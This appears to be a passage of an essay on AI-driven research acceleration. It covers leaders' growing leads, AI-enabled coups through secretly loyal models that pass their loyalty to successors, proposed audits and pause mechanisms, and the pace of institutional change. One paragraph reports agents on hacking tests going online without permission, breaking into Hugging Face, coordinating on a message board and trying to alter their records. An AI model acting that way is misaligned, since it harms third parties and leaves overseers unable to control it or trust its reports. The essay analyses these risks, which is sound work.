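### Whether the lag would grow

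All of these measurements come from a period when people still directed the research. Even if followers stay four months behind, that delay will represent more progress once research speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the present rate.

The lag might also get longer. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI points out that a company with more compute can run more of the best AI systems on its own research, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute doesn't. If the leaders stop selling access to their strongest models, followers can no longer train on those models' output, which is probably the kind of copying that has helped them most. Anyone who wants to copy a new model also has to train one, which takes about three months even if they know exactly what to do.

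On the other hand, the followers will also have automated researchers, which may be better at reconstructing a rival's method from hints than at inventing one. Secrets also leak when researchers change jobs, and a spy who steals the file containing a finished model gets the whole model at once. The owner of a secret model also gives up the income from selling it, which pays for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 because customers could use its models.

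A developer can avoid that choice by selling its previous model and keeping the newest for its own research. This seems the most likely way for a lead to grow, and outsiders would find it hard to notice because the models they could buy would keep improving at a pace that caused no alarm. Hanson's argument that rivals can trade with each other would apply only to the models the leader sold.

A longer lag would help a few people in charge of a company that already leads, but an independent team with 3% of OpenAI's compute would fall further behind unless it had found something like Byrnes's missing method.

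### Power without other people's cooperation

Seizing power has usually taken a lot of people. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who keep the government running and technicians who keep the power on. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse.

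AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader instead of the law. Human soldiers have consciences and families that may lead them to refuse an order, but whoever trains an AI system can influence what it will refuse to do.

The loyalty could also be secret. A few people with access to a model's training might make it serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse, because a secretly loyal model that helps build its successor could pass the loyalty on, and the group would then have to tamper with only one generation.

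Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. With millions of automated strategists and programmers, they wouldn't have to recruit many human ones. This danger depends most on how long their lead lasts.

Chan and colleagues apply the same concern to states. A modest lead in military research might become a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming could be tempted to attack first. They also mention that people with privileged access to frontier systems could use those systems to persuade important decision-makers one by one.

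There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind would be easy. Software can't occupy a building, so the plotters will still need soldiers until armies use large numbers of robots, and a shortage of robots would limit them more than a shortage of ideas. Rivals a few months behind would have capable AI systems of their own and a strong incentive to use them in defense. The owners of data centers could also switch off the machines if they realized in time what was happening.

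The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems completely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to work on separately. The agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. If plotters relied on systems like these to carry out a coup, the systems might keep the power for themselves. This risk offers everyone else little reassurance. It might not deter an overconfident plotter, and it shrinks as developers get better at making AI do what its operator wants. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner would not seize power for itself, but it would make a coup by its owner easier unless it also refused to help with one.

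Most of these scenarios start inside a government or a leading company, where a few people already control an enormous amount of compute. The small team of outsiders in Hanson's comic-book plot would first have to acquire that compute.

### Safeguards

Chan and colleagues want governments to learn what AI companies are doing internally before trying to control it. Existing rules mostly don't cover AI that a company uses only for its own research, or don't specify what the company must report. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast efficiency is improving, and how each company splits its spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Companies might also have to let outsiders test a system before using it internally, or accept permanent auditors, much as American nuclear plants have resident inspectors.

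They would also prepare ways to slow AI development. A government could allow further development only with good monitoring, or limit how much a company's systems may improve within a given period. Data-center operators could agree in advance on how to pause particular research jobs. Countries could share incident reports and develop ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

Some of the proposals are meant to protect the checks on power. Governments could require their AI systems to follow the law, and could publish the rules those systems work under. Citizens' groups could get access to strong AI early enough to detect and contest abuses. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that democratic countries should spread data centers and the essential parts of the chip industry among themselves, so that no single country controls all of them.

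These measures can also go wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow research could use it against every company except a favored one. Spreading the strongest AI widely weakens any would-be dictator, but it also gives the same abilities to more people who might build biological weapons. Auditors can do little good if the company controls which evidence becomes public, as Anthropic largely did when METR assessed its research.

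The proposals mainly target companies with frontier systems, which run in large data centers that inspectors can find. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system could train on a single gaming card, inspectors wouldn't know where to look. The safeguards therefore work best when a small group depends most on others.

### How quickly organizations can change

Even a group that built vastly better AI might find the rest of the world slow to respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They still expect AI to transform society, keep improving quickly and remain widely available.

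Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so cures won't arrive as fast as candidate drugs. They criticize people who end the argument there instead of asking whether trials could be faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations, and which rules would have to change first. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining subject to its institutions.

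The argument is convincing about hospitals, schools and courts, but slow change there would delay the effects of an intelligence explosion much more than the explosion itself. The explosion requires only AI companies to change. An AI company can use a better model in its own research the same day, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a profession, and its staff are among the most enthusiastic users of AI.

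That delay could make things more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technology arriving in a decade while people think and meet at their usual speed. They compare it to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had run ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Harmful uses may also need less cooperation than protective ones. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree about the danger, since they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want it to become central.

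Slow adoption can still hold back AI capability by limiting how much developers can spend on chips. Frontier developers buy chips with revenue and with investment that depends on future revenue. If hospitals, banks and factories take many years to find uses for better AI, the spending that Epoch AI describes can't keep doubling, and an intelligence explosion that needs new chips will stall. A company that could produce an intelligence explosion with the chips it already had wouldn't face this limit.
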